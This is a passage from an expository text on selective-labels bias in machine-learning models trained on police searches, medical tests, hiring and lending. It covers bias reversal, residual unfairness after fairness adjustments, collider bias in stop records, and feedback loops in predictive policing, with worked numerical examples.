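In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) use the term disparate censorship for cases where doctors test patient groups at different rates and untested patients count as negative. They distinguish it from undertesting, where doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship can occur without undertesting, for example when doctors test older patients more because older patients are sicker. If doctors test two groups equally often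 although one is sicker, the sicker group can be undertested even though there is no disparate censorship.

A low predicted risk spares someone a police search, but in medicine it can keep a patient from getting a test or treatment, so the harm there falls on the group that doctors examine too little.

Different testing rates do not always harm a model. Chang and colleagues measured whether a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well within and between groups. They assumed that the recorded features include every direct cause of the disease and that tests are accurate. If the groups have the same features and the same disease risk, a model that does not use group membership ranks patients equally well within and between groups, even with undertesting. If the groups differ only in how common risky features are, undertesting the higher-risk group can create a gap in ranking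 quality. In simulations with ten features, this gap grew as doctors demanded a higher risk before testing that group. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap within groups stayed at or below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because there were fewer sick patients to miss.

The third case is a disease that presents differently in each group, as heart attacks can in women and men. The model then ranks patients within a group correctly only if doctors choose whom to test by the combination of symptoms that indicates the disease in that group. A doctor who looks for the typical male symptoms will miss high-risk women and test lower-risk ones, so the model learns the wrong symptoms for women.

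Racial differences in testing can be modest, and their direction can depend on the test. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. White patients were more likely to get a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Ann Arbor, and more likely to get a blood culture, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which helps diagnose heart attacks, by 2.1 and 2.2 points. Before matching, the Boston gap in blood counts was 9.1 points. The study could not measure the effect on a trained model, since that would require correct diagnoses for untested patients.

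Two later papers treat the outcomes of unexamined people as unknown. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) presents an algorithm for estimating them, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an analyst can still learn about the trade-off between a model's fairness and its accuracy.

### A simulation on New York stops

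Rambachan and Roth also tested their results on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which by their count include over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, so that they knew every outcome, and randomly split these searches into two parts. They fitted a model to the first part to predict contraband from the recorded features, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then applied the model to the second part and treated people as unsearched if their predicted risk fell below a threshold set for their race.

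This gave them artificial records from officers with a known degree of prejudice. They hid the stated reasons, which served as U, and trained a new model on each of the three labels. The share of people counted as searched in the artificial records stayed at half, but the Black share of those searches rose from 80% to 95% as the thresholds for the two groups moved apart.

The results matched the theorems. As prejudice increased, the model trained on Y among searched people placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while the models trained on S and Y × S placed more.

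In the simulation, unlike in Theorem 1, the total number of searches was fixed. Every extra search of a Black person meant one fewer search of a white person, so the threshold for white people had to rise. By the logic of the theorem, the higher threshold raises the model's predictions for white people, while the predictions for Black people fall. Some of the shift in rankings therefore comes from harsher scores for white people.

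The artificial officers also followed the theory exactly, searching everyone above a threshold in order of estimated risk, so the simulation doesn't test whether New York's officers made their decisions this way. But it is good evidence that the stated reasons for stops contain enough information for prejudice to change a model's rankings noticeably.

### Hiring and lending

A prejudiced lender or employer accepts fewer people from the disfavored group and so creates fewer labels for it, unlike a prejudiced officer, whose extra searches create more. Rambachan and Roth show that the bias still reverses in this setting. The decision-maker accepts a person if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR, where Y is a good outcome such as repayment, so prejudice raises the threshold for the disfavored group.

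Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 loan applicants with identical recorded features. In each group, 200 applicants have a reassuring trait that the loan officer can see but the file doesn't record. Of these, 90% would repay, compared with 70% of the other 800, for an average of 74%. The bank requires at least a 65% chance of repayment from the comparison group and 80% from the disfavored group, so it accepts everyone in the first group but only the 200 applicants with the trait in the second.

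A model trained on repayment among borrowers predicts a repayment rate of 74% for the comparison group and 90% for the disfavored group. Any cutoff between those figures would accept all of the disfavored group and none of the comparison group. A model trained on the bank's decisions would instead predict an acceptance rate of 100% for the comparison group and 20% for the disfavored group, reproducing the bank's prejudice.

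Rambachan and Roth therefore distinguish a model's statistical error from how favorable its predictions are to a group. In lending, more prejudice makes predictions for the disfavored group less accurate, here by 16 points, and the error favors the group. In searches, more prejudice makes predictions for the targeted group more accurate, which also favors that group. A favorable error can still do harm, since the model would approve some applicants who go on to default.

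Conversely, if an employer deliberately accepts weaker applicants from one group, the group's members in the training data will have weaker unrecorded traits on average. The model will then predict worse performance for the group than it would have without the policy.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used résumés sent to a large American company, which learns whether it would hire an applicant only if it interviews them. An ordinary model, trained on past interviews and updated with new results, would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. It would also have raised the estimated share of interviewees the company hired from 10% to 32%.

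This does not contradict the theorem. The company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. If the screeners had used valuable information that the model lacked, the applicants chosen by stricter screeners should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Screeners saw largely the same résumés as the model, so they had almost no extra information that could produce bias reversal. The label was also the company's own hiring decision, so any prejudice among the interviewers could have entered it directly. Li and colleagues checked this concern only in part, by showing that their models' scores were related to job ratings and promotions for a small group of employees.

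### Officers who misjudge risk

Theorem 1 assumes that officers rank people correctly by risk. Rambachan and Roth relax this assumption by adding random error to each officer's estimate of risk. The result still holds if the error is unrelated to the unrecorded information and has an "increasing hazard", a condition on the shape of its distribution that the normal distribution meets. Under this condition, lowering the search threshold raises the chance of a search by a larger factor for low-risk people than for high-risk people.

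For instance, suppose officers with little prejudice search 40% of the people with the sign and 5% of those without it. They find contraband on 34 of the 120 people they search, a hit rate of 28%. If more prejudice raises the search rates to 60% and 20%, the hit rate falls to 20% (56 of 280). If it instead doubles both rates, to 80% and 10%, the hit rate stays at 28% (68 of 240) and there is no reversal.

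Texas looks like the second case. Feigenberg and Miller compared highway troopers who made speeding stops at similar places and times, so it was close to random which trooper stopped a given driver. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. The same pattern appeared when they followed drivers across several stops and when they compared stops on either side of the borders between patrol areas. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers couldn't tell which of the drivers they might search were more likely to be carrying contraband.

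With troopers like these, a lower search threshold for Black drivers would barely change a model trained on Y among searched drivers, while models trained on S or Y × S would reflect the whole difference in search rates. However, the finding covers a limited range of search rates, from 0% for troopers at the 10th percentile to 3% at the 90th. A force that searched everyone would presumably find contraband less often per search.

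If officers rank people's risk in the wrong order, bias reversal can turn into inheritance. Suppose an officer is suspicious of hooded sweatshirts, and 200 of the 800 people without the sign wear one. She searches only those 200 and finds contraband on 5% of them. A more prejudiced officer searches the entire group and finds it on 12%. The model's prediction rises from 5% to 12% as prejudice increases.

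The theorem therefore covers some stereotypes but may not cover others. An officer who overestimates the risk of every member of a group by the same amount behaves exactly as if she had a lower threshold for that group, so the theorem applies. An officer who reads the same gesture as threatening in one group and harmless in another may change the order in which she searches people, and then the theorem may not apply. Rambachan and Roth say that stereotypes, and judgments that are noisier for one group, might lead to different conclusions.

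Officers can create a gap in predicted risk without any prejudice if they judge one group less accurately. Suppose they search 200 people in each group. Everyone they search in the first group has the sign, but they recognize it less reliably in the second, so only half of the people they search there have it. In the second group, they find contraband on 40 of the 100 people with the sign and 5 of the 100 without it. The model predicts 22.5% for this group and 40% for the first, although both groups have the same risk and officers searched them equally often.

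*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination. It finds signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk. Theorem 1 covers accurate statistical discrimination, because the officer's estimate of risk already depends on R, but it does not cover inaccurate beliefs. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives a statistical test for whether decision-makers such as judges and doctors make systematic mistakes with the information they have.

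### Planted and ignored evidence

Rambachan and Roth's assumption of correct labels fails if officers fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against white people. Either practice makes the model's predictions harsher toward Black people relative to white people, which can offset bias reversal.

How much dishonesty it would take to equalize the two groups' predictions depends on how strongly officers select on unrecorded information. In the running example, officers search 880 innocent people in the targeted group and would have to plant contraband on about 32% of them to raise the group's prediction to the comparison group's 40%. Alternatively, they would have to ignore 70% of the contraband they found in the comparison group. In the Texas figures, Black and white hit rates differ by only 3.5 points, and false finds in about 5% of the fruitless searches of Black drivers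 would close the gap.

### Models that do not use race

Law or policy may forbid a developer to use race as a feature. If the other features reveal race perfectly, the model's predictions stay the same, and a model trained on Y among searched people still shows bias reversal.

If the recorded features do not reveal race, the model gives both groups the same prediction, so prejudice against one group affects both. In the running example, the two groups have identical recorded features, so a model without race pools them. If officers use the 20% threshold for everyone, the pooled hit rate is 40%. If they search the whole targeted group, it falls to 17% (200 finds in 1,200 searches), so the fruitless searches of the targeted group also lower the predicted risk of the comparison group. With S as the label, the pooled prediction rises from 20% to 60%, so members of the comparison group appear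 three times as likely to warrant a search, although officers treated them no differently.

Between these extremes, the effect depends on which additional people are searched. Rambachan and Roth imagine a single recorded feature that nearly all white people have and nearly all Black people lack. The feature could be living in a particular neighborhood. If prejudice leads officers to search more of the few Black people who live in the mostly white neighborhood, the hit rate there falls, and the lower scores go mostly to white residents. If the extra searches take place in the mostly Black neighborhood, the lower scores go mostly to Black residents.

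Removing race helps even less when the labels themselves are biased. *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (2025) simulated recruitment data with a bias against one group and trained a model without the group variable. The model almost always recovered the bias from the other features, unless the bias was small and those features were only weakly related to the group.

### More lenient does not mean fair

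Theorem 1 compares predictions for the same group under different degrees of prejudice. It does not show that a model trained on prejudiced searches treats the group fairly, or even that it treats the group better than other groups.

Suppose that 100 people in the targeted group show a strong sign of carrying contraband and have a 75% chance of carrying it, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. The group's average is still 12%. A prejudiced officer applies a search threshold of 20% to the comparison group and 10% to the targeted group, but in the targeted group she still searches only the 100 people with the sign. The model then predicts 75% for the targeted group and 40% for the comparison group, although the two groups have the same average risk. The theorem still holds, since a threshold of 5% would lead her to search everyone in the targeted group, which would lower its prediction to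 12%.

Rambachan and Roth draw a narrower conclusion about fairness, that officers' prejudice can't be the basic source of a model's unfairness to Black people. A model trained on unprejudiced searches would predict the same risk for white people as a model trained on prejudiced searches, and the same or higher risk for Black people. So if the model trained on prejudiced searches is unfair to Black people, the other would be at least as unfair. The argument is sound within their assumptions, but it covers only the model's predictions, not the harm of the extra searches that made those predictions more lenient.

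In their work on bail, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) define an algorithm as discriminatory if its inputs differ systematically between groups among people who would have the same outcome. By this standard, the model in the last example discriminates, because an innocent person in the targeted group gets a score of 75% and an innocent person in the comparison group gets 40%. Developers sometimes respond to such gaps by adjusting the model until its error rates are equal across groups. Kallus and Zhou (2018) found that if this adjustment uses only people with known outcomes, the model can remain unfair to the group that faced the prejudice. This appears to be the opposite of bias reversal.

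## Why a fairness check on searched people can fail for the whole population

When a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, developers can adjust it until the error rates match. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, found that if this adjustment uses only people whose outcomes were recorded, the model can still target more innocent people in the group that officers screened more harshly. This can happen with the same records that produce bias reversal, where more prejudice against a group lowers its predicted risk.

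### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Suppose a department plans to search anyone whose predicted risk reaches a threshold, and let D = 1 if it would search a given person. Equal opportunity, a standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires that innocent people in both groups face the same chance of a search:

P(D=1 | Y=0, R=0) = P(D=1 | Y=0, R=1).

Equalized odds requires the same of people who are carrying contraband as well:

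P(D=1 | Y=1, R=0) = P(D=1 | Y=1, R=1).

Equal opportunity protects people who merit the favorable decision, such as borrowers who would repay. In searches, the favorable decision is not to search someone, so Kallus and Zhou code innocence as Y = 1, and their formulas reverse the coding used here.

Hardt, Price and Srebro's method can meet either standard without retraining the model. It equalizes the error rates by giving each group its own score threshold, sometimes with a lottery for people near the threshold. But both standards compare people with the same Y, and the file contains Y only for people officers searched.

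### Equal on file, unequal on the street

Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 innocent people, whose recorded features put them at a risk of 4%, 20% or 50%. Officers search everyone in the targeted group, but in the comparison group they mostly search people who look risky. Within each risk level they choose whom to search at random, so outcomes are missing at random and the model learns the correct risks for both groups.

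| Recorded risk | Innocent people in each group | Searched, comparison group | Searched, targeted group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 600 | 60 | 600 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 300 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the department searches anyone with a predicted risk of 50%, it will wrongly target 100 of the 1,000 innocent people in each group. This rule satisfies equal opportunity, but the developer sees only the searched people. Among them, the rule wrongly targets 80 of 200 in the comparison group (40%) and 100 of 1,000 in the targeted group (10%), so the model looks unfair to the comparison group.

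To make the rates on file match, the developer lowers the threshold for the targeted group to 20%. The rule now wrongly targets 400 of that group's 1,000 searched innocent people, and both groups' rates on file are 40%. In the full population, the rates are 10% for the comparison group and 40% for the targeted group, so the adjustment has made the rule unfair. The developer could instead be more lenient toward the comparison group, searching only a quarter of its people with a 50% risk, chosen by lottery. The rates on file would then match at 10%, but the true rates would be 2.5% for the comparison group and 10% for the targeted group.

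Kallus and Zhou give a formula for the gap that remains. Let W(t) be the share of a group's innocent people whose predicted risk is at least t, and let W^S(t) be the same share among those on file. The difference between them measures how far the file overstates the group's rate of wrongful targeting:

Δ(t) = W^S(t) − W(t).

The adjustment picks a threshold for each group, t₀ and t₁, so that the two rates on file are equal. Those rates therefore cancel when one group's true rate is subtracted from the other's:

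W₁(t₁) − W₀(t₀) = Δ₀(t₀) − Δ₁(t₁).

In the example, the file overstates the comparison group's rate by 30 points and the targeted group's by 0, and the remaining gap is 30 points.

### Disparate benefit of the doubt

Kallus and Zhou call this pattern disparate benefit of the doubt. Officers give comparison-group members the benefit of the doubt when they search them only if they look risky, so the searched innocent people from that group look riskier than its innocent people in general. In the strong form of the pattern, searched innocent people look at least as risky as innocent people in general in the comparison group (Δ₀(t) ≥ 0) and no riskier in the targeted group (Δ₁(t) ≤ 0). Both conditions hold at every threshold t, and the two differences are not both zero throughout. Then no equal-opportunity adjustment based on data from searched people can favor the targeted group, and at least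 one will disadvantage it.

This condition is hard to meet, because officers who search sensibly will search riskier-looking people in both groups, which makes the innocent people on file look riskier than innocent people in general. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove a result under a weaker condition. If Δ₀(t) > Δ₁(t′) for every pair of thresholds in some range, any adjustment whose thresholds both fall in that range disadvantages the targeted group. So officers can cause the problem even if they favor risky-looking people in both groups, as long as they do so more selectively in one.

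Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a class with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. In the simulation, past lenders had approved applicants based on these two features. They found that if an adjustment approved the same share of each class's creditworthy people among those past lenders had approved, at any rate from 58% to 95%, it would approve a smaller share of all creditworthy applicants in the disadvantaged class than in the other.

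Whether a fairness adjustment works for the whole population depends on how the screening varies with the recorded features, not on how much search rates differ between groups. If officers searched 80% of one group and 20% of the other, choosing purely by lottery, the innocent people on file would be a representative sample of each group's innocent people, and an adjustment based on them would work. Kallus and Zhou showed with old credit card records that the pattern of screening can change which group the adjusted rules disadvantage. When they hid the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, adjusted rules over a range of error rates disadvantaged younger people. When they hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the rules disadvantaged older people.

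### The New York case study

Kallus and Zhou also applied their method to New York's stop-and-frisk records. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon would be unarmed. The model used precinct, sex, the location of the stop and 30 recorded reasons for suspicion, but not race. They then used the stop records to adjust the threshold for each racial group, and asked how the adjusted model would treat New Yorkers at large if police used it to decide whom to stop and search.

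Nobody has outcome data for the whole population of New York, so Kallus and Zhou estimated the error rates by reweighting the stops. They took each precinct's racial makeup from the Census Bureau's 2010 American Community Survey. They weighted each stop by the share of city residents who were of that person's race and lived in that precinct, divided by the share of stops that involved people of that race in that precinct. A stop therefore counts for more when police stopped few people from that group relative to its size. They capped the weights at 10.

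On the stop records, the equal-opportunity adjustment wrongly targets 11% of innocent people in every group, and the equalized-odds adjustment wrongly targets 14% and misses 20% of armed people. The estimates for the city are:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people wrongly targeted, equalized odds | Armed people missed, equalized odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
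| White | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| Other | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |

Under the formula above, the 9-point gap between white and white Hispanic people arises because the file gives the right rate for white people but understates the rate for white Hispanic people by 9 points. The last column adds to the disparity, because the model that wrongly targets white people least also lets the most armed white people go.

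These estimates depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random. Kallus and Zhou argue that this is reasonable because screeners can see only a person's characteristics, not the outcome, in advance. But officers can see characteristics they don't record, such as a bulge, and some of these predict who is armed.

The second assumption is that, within a precinct and race, the other features are distributed the same way among residents as among people whom police stopped. Those features include the reasons for suspicion, so the estimate treats residents as if they made "furtive movements" as often as the people who were stopped. The result is best read as describing a city whose residents resemble past suspects.

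Within one race, the weights vary only by precinct, so the rate for white Hispanic people can rise from 11% to 20% only if innocent people in that group had higher scores in precincts where police stopped few of them relative to the number living there. Perhaps residents of those precincts are armed more often, or officers there may have stopped people only on strong grounds, some unrecorded. In the second case, the model would have learned a high risk that does not apply to most residents. That would be the selective labels error, and reweighting by precinct and race would not remove it.

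The study treats the stop as the point of selection, although officers do not frisk everyone they stop. People they stopped but did not frisk presumably count as unarmed, the coding that produces disparate censorship. Because the weights are capped, residents whom police almost never stopped also count for less than their share of the city.

### How this fits with bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth's theorem is about a group's predicted risk, while Kallus and Zhou's result is about error rates after an adjustment that gives each group its own threshold. Shifting all of a group's scores up or down doesn't change those error rates, because the threshold shifts with them. If a model understates one group's risk, for example, that group gets a lower threshold.

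In the earlier example of bias reversal, everyone had the same recorded features, and the predictions were 40% for the comparison group and 12% for the targeted group. At a common threshold of 20%, the department would search every innocent person in the comparison group and none in the targeted group. This violates equal opportunity, and a check on searched people would show the gap as clearly as a check on the whole population. Because the records don't distinguish members of the same group, the developer would have to equalize the search rates by searching an equal share of each group by lottery. This adjustment would therefore remove the leniency that bias reversal had given the targeted group.

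A fairness adjustment cannot remove differences in who is on file within each group. When prejudice leads officers to search more people in one group, the extra people may differ from those already searched in recorded ways, unrecorded ways, or both. An unrecorded difference, such as being less nervous, leads to bias reversal. If the difference is recorded, such as age or location, the predictions can stay correct, but the innocent people on file have lower predicted risk, so the adjustment lowers the group's threshold.

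Kallus and Zhou's formula, unlike bias reversal, holds whether or not officers select on unrecorded information. They need outcomes to be missing at random only to treat a score as a person's true risk and to estimate error rates for the city. Rambachan and Roth apply their model to people whom police have already stopped, while Kallus and Zhou apply theirs to all New York residents. Officers probably select on both recorded and unrecorded information, so an unadjusted model could be too lenient toward an over-searched group and become too harsh once a developer has "corrected" it.

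### People who never enter the stop data

A check on everyone police stopped would avoid some of these problems, if their outcomes were known, but it would still leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, estimates of discrimination from police records are biased, even when they describe only the people investigated. The usual method can badly understate discrimination or hide it completely. Most of this research concerns the use of force, but the problem affects any outcome recorded only after a stop.

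*The role of collider bias in understanding statistics on racially biased policing* (Fenton, Neil and Frazier, 2020) explains the effect with invented numbers from a news article. Of 100 people, 50 are Black and 50 are white, and 10 in each group carry contraband. Police stop 5 of the 10 carriers in each group. Among people without contraband, they stop 25 of the 40 Black people and 15 of the 40 white people. They use force on 4 of the 5 stopped carriers in each group, 8 of the 25 stopped Black people without contraband, and 4 of the 15 stopped white people without it. The paper prints "1 in 5" for the carriers, but its totals require 4 in 5.

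| | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped | 30 | 20 |
| Subjected to force | 12 | 8 |
| Force, as a share of everyone | 24% | 16% |
| Force, as a share of people stopped | 40% | 40% |

An analyst with only the stop records would find identical rates of force for Black and white people, although a Black person in the whole population was one and a half times as likely as a white person to experience it. Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, and in this example race and contraband both influence whether police stop someone. Looking only at people who were stopped creates a link between race and contraband that does not exist in the population. Here, 25% of the white people stopped were carrying contraband, compared with 17% of the Black people stopped. Police use force more often on carriers, so the larger share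 of carriers among the white people stopped hides the harsher treatment of Black people who had nothing.

A contraband model trained on the same 30 and 20 stops would be wrong even if officers searched everyone they stopped. It would predict a rate of 25% for white people and 17% for Black people, when the true rate for both is 20%.

One remedy is to add the missing people back to the data. In the example, police stopped 10 more Black people than white people, although the groups are the same size and carry contraband equally often. An analyst who believed that police would not have stopped a third of these Black people if they had been white could add 10 white people to the file, none of whom experienced force. The force rates would then be 12 in 30 (40%) for Black people and 8 in 30 (27%) for white people, which restores the true ratio of 1.5. The correction by Knox and colleagues also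 requires a number, ρ, for the severity of racial bias in the decision to stop. They took ρ from a separate analysis. *Corrigendum*, by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, later returned to the values behind their published estimates.

Some statisticians defend estimates that use only stops by assuming subset ignorability, which means that among people stopped in similar circumstances, race is unrelated to how officers would have treated them. A follow-up paper, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, proves that this assumption can hold only if selection bias exactly cancels omitted-variable bias.

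### Varying two assumptions at once

Adding the missing people back to the data also requires an assumption about whom officers encounter. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) examine both assumptions together in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, using New York stops from 2003 to 2013. They first choose a level of discrimination in stops. They assume that officers never use force without a stop and never stop someone only because the person is white. Under these assumptions, the data are missing only one kind of relevant encounter: those where an officer let a white person pass without using force but would have stopped a Black or Hispanic person. The chosen level of discrimination determines how many of these encounters to add.

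Their second step drops the assumption that, in the same patrol area and at the same time of day, every encounter is equally likely to be with a minority civilian. They let the odds differ between encounters by up to a factor Γ (gamma), where Γ = 1 means no difference. If the officers who use force most readily also prefer to patrol blocks with more Black residents, Black people would experience more force than white people in the same precinct, even when each officer treats everyone alike.

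At plausible levels of discrimination in stops, Leavitt and colleagues find a substantial racial disparity in force. The evidence that officers treat minority civilians more harshly in otherwise identical encounters is much weaker, since a small departure from equal odds could overturn that conclusion. Officers can choose which blocks to patrol but not who lives there, so the researchers used census data to check whether departures of that size were possible. In most areas, the blocks differ enough to allow them, though this does not show that officers patrol in this way. Correcting for people missing from the data therefore strengthens the evidence of a disparity but leaves its cause open.

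### Using the officers who arrest most

Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, studied arrests in Chicago and Seattle. The people missing from their data are those whom officers could have arrested but did not, and they estimated the number of these people instead of assuming it. Officers used force on 2.3% of the non-Black people they arrested, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher.

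Researchers estimated the racial makeup of everyone who could have been arrested by comparing officers on the same kind of assignment. Black people made up a smaller share of arrests by officers who made more arrests per shift. An officer who arrests nearly everyone who could be arrested has little room to select by race, so the people arrested by the most active officers should resemble the whole pool. By this estimate, Black people made up about 49% of the pool, compared with 56% of those arrested.

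The correction follows from these figures. If π is the Black share of the pool and π_s the Black share of arrests, a non-Black person's chance of arrest, relative to a Black person's, is

[π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π_s) / π_s] = (0.49 / 0.51) × (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 0.75.

If officers had arrested non-Black people as readily as Black people, they would have made about a third more arrests of non-Black people and used force in none of the additional ones. The share of non-Black arrests involving force would have fallen from 2.3% to about 1.7%, and the racial gap would have doubled from 0.55 to 1.1 percentage points. Goncalves and colleagues attribute about 70% of this gap to differences that remain among people of the same gender and age arrested for the same type of offense.

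The method assumes that officers with the same assignment encounter the same potential arrests, and that there is at least one officer who would arrest everyone any other officer would arrest. Goncalves and colleagues tested the two assumptions jointly and could not reject them, which is somewhat reassuring, though officers who make many arrests may also look for different offenses. The pool consists of people whom at least one officer would arrest. If every officer arrests Black people for conduct they all overlook in others, those Black people are included in the pool, and the corrected gap is too small.

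One of the most disputed findings in earlier research by the economist Roland Fryer was that police shootings showed, if anything, a gap in the opposite direction from what most people expected. Correcting for the same degree of selection shrank that gap but did not reverse it.

### Stops that officers do not report

These methods assume that officers record the stops they make, which New York police often fail to do. A federal court appointed the NYPD Monitor to check that the department's stops, frisks and searches are lawful. The monitor's team reviews body-worn camera videos for Terry stops, in which an officer detains someone on reasonable suspicion, and checks whether the officer filed a report. In a corrected report of October 2026, the team estimated that officers failed to report over 5,500 Terry stops in 2025, or 18% of the total. Officers had recorded some of these as lower-level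 encounters. In 2022, they failed to report 40% of stops.

The audit's own sample was also skewed, because the monitor's team reviewed a fixed number of videos from each category, such as low-level encounters and formal stops, regardless of how common each category was. Officers had failed to report 26% of the stops in that sample. When the team reweighted the results to match the actual mix of encounters, the figure fell to 18%. *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) put the number of unreported stops at almost 10,000, far above the corrected estimate. The team could make the correction because the department records how many videos are in each category, but nobody has a count of the people officers might have stopped.

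Stop reports are also missing for some encounters that officers did class as stops. NYPD Monitor's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025) found no report for 23% of the people stopped in these encounters. NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) had warned that underreporting limits the reliability of analyses based only on reported stops.

The effect on a model depends on which stops officers don't report. A stop that turns up a gun usually leads to an arrest, which creates other paperwork, so most unreported stops probably found nothing. If all of them found nothing and officers searched everyone they stopped, a true hit rate of 10% would appear in the file as about 12%. If officers were more likely to skip the report after finding nothing on a Black person, the file would overstate the hit rate for Black people by more than for others. The outcome test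 would then understate discrimination against Black people, and a model would overstate their risk.

### Testing for a less discriminatory alternative

Regulators often want to know whether the current model is fair and whether a better one is available. Under American employment law, a hiring procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful, even if it serves a business need, when an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less disparity. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez study how to tell whether such an alternative exists when many outcomes are missing.

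Each possible algorithm can be described by three numbers: its error for one group, its error for the other, and the size of the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. One algorithm dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of algorithms that no other algorithm dominates. An algorithm that is off the frontier has a less discriminatory or more accurate alternative that is no worse on the other measures.

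Liu, Molinari and Velez can test a yes-or-no algorithm without assuming anything about how officers choose whom to search, when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that the algorithm flags. Statistical parity does not depend on outcomes, so missing labels cannot distort it as they distort equal opportunity. If no possible set of missing outcomes would put the algorithm on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

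Suppose a model flags everyone with features x for a search. In each of two groups of equal size, 1,000 people have those features, and officers searched 600 of them and found contraband on 60. The model is wrong about at least the 540 searched people in each group who had none. If the department stopped flagging people with features x, the model would miss the 60 known carriers, plus 400 more if every unsearched person carried contraband. That is at most 460 errors in each group, at least 80 fewer than before, and the gap in flagging rates between the groups would not change.

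In the original example of a thousand stops, the officer searched 200 people and found contraband on 80. Flagging everyone could produce anywhere from 120 to 920 errors, and flagging nobody from 80 to 880, so we cannot tell from the records which is better. Changing who is flagged is certain to reduce errors only if, for some group of people, the recorded outcomes alone establish whether most of them carry contraband. Such cases will be rare in California, where officers search few of the people they stop, and more common in New York.

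If outcomes are missing at random and people of every kind had a real chance of being searched, Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate the whole frontier and test for an alternative under any measure of accuracy or fairness, including measures that depend on outcomes. They have not yet applied either approach to real records, and in their October 2026 draft they describe the software and empirical applications as under development.

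## What happens when the model chooses the next searches

In the cases so far, officers chose whom to search and a model learned from the results. Once a department uses the model's scores to choose searches, those scores also determine the model's future training data. Officers search people with high scores, developers retrain the model on the results, and the retrained model produces the next scores. This feedback loop corrects some errors and leaves others in place indefinitely.

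### Which errors the loop corrects

Suppose a department searches anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Every month, police stop 1,000 people from each of three groups.

| Group | True rate | First score | First month | Score after retraining | Second month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6% | 14% | Search all | 6% | Search nobody |
| B | 15% | 8% | Search nobody | 8% | Search nobody |
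| C | 15% | 14% | Search all | 15% | Search all |

The first scores for groups A and B are wrong by about the same amount. Officers search everyone in group A and find contraband on only 60 people, so that group's score falls to the true rate. They search nobody in group B, so the model gets no outcomes that could correct its 8% score, and 150 people with contraband pass through every month.

The share of all carriers that officers catch falls from 58% in the first month to 42% in the second, but the department can't calculate that share because it depends on the true rate in group B. The department can calculate the hit rate, which rises from 10.5% (210 of 2,000 searches) to 15% (150 of 1,000), so the model would appear to be improving.

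A score can also end up too low by chance. Suppose a group's true rate is 12%, and its first score comes from 50 searches. There is a 27% chance that officers find contraband on four people or fewer, which would put the score at 8% or lower and end the searches. A group with a true rate of 8% can also score 12% by chance, but then officers keep searching it and the score comes down. The errors that remain therefore tend to be underestimates.

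Retraining the model on the searches it prompts can correct an overestimate. In the example of the thousand stops, officers searched only the 200 people with a suspicious sign, and the model predicted a 40% chance of contraband for everyone. If the department then searches all 1,000 people because of that score, it finds contraband on 120, and the retrained model predicts the correct 12%. When the score alone decides, unrecorded information no longer affects which people with the same recorded features are searched. But overlap fails, because people below the threshold have no chance of a search.

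If officers can override the score, the hidden selection returns. With a threshold of 20%, the corrected model recommends searching nobody. Officers who still search the 200 people with the sign will find contraband on 80 of them, and a model retrained on that month's searches will predict 40% again. The prediction would alternate between 40% and 12% as long as the department retrained only on the latest month.

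### Drug policing in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of a feedback loop in policing concerns where officers patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake models, predicts the next day's crime in each square of a city grid from the type, place and time of recorded crimes. Police then send extra patrols to the squares with the highest predictions.

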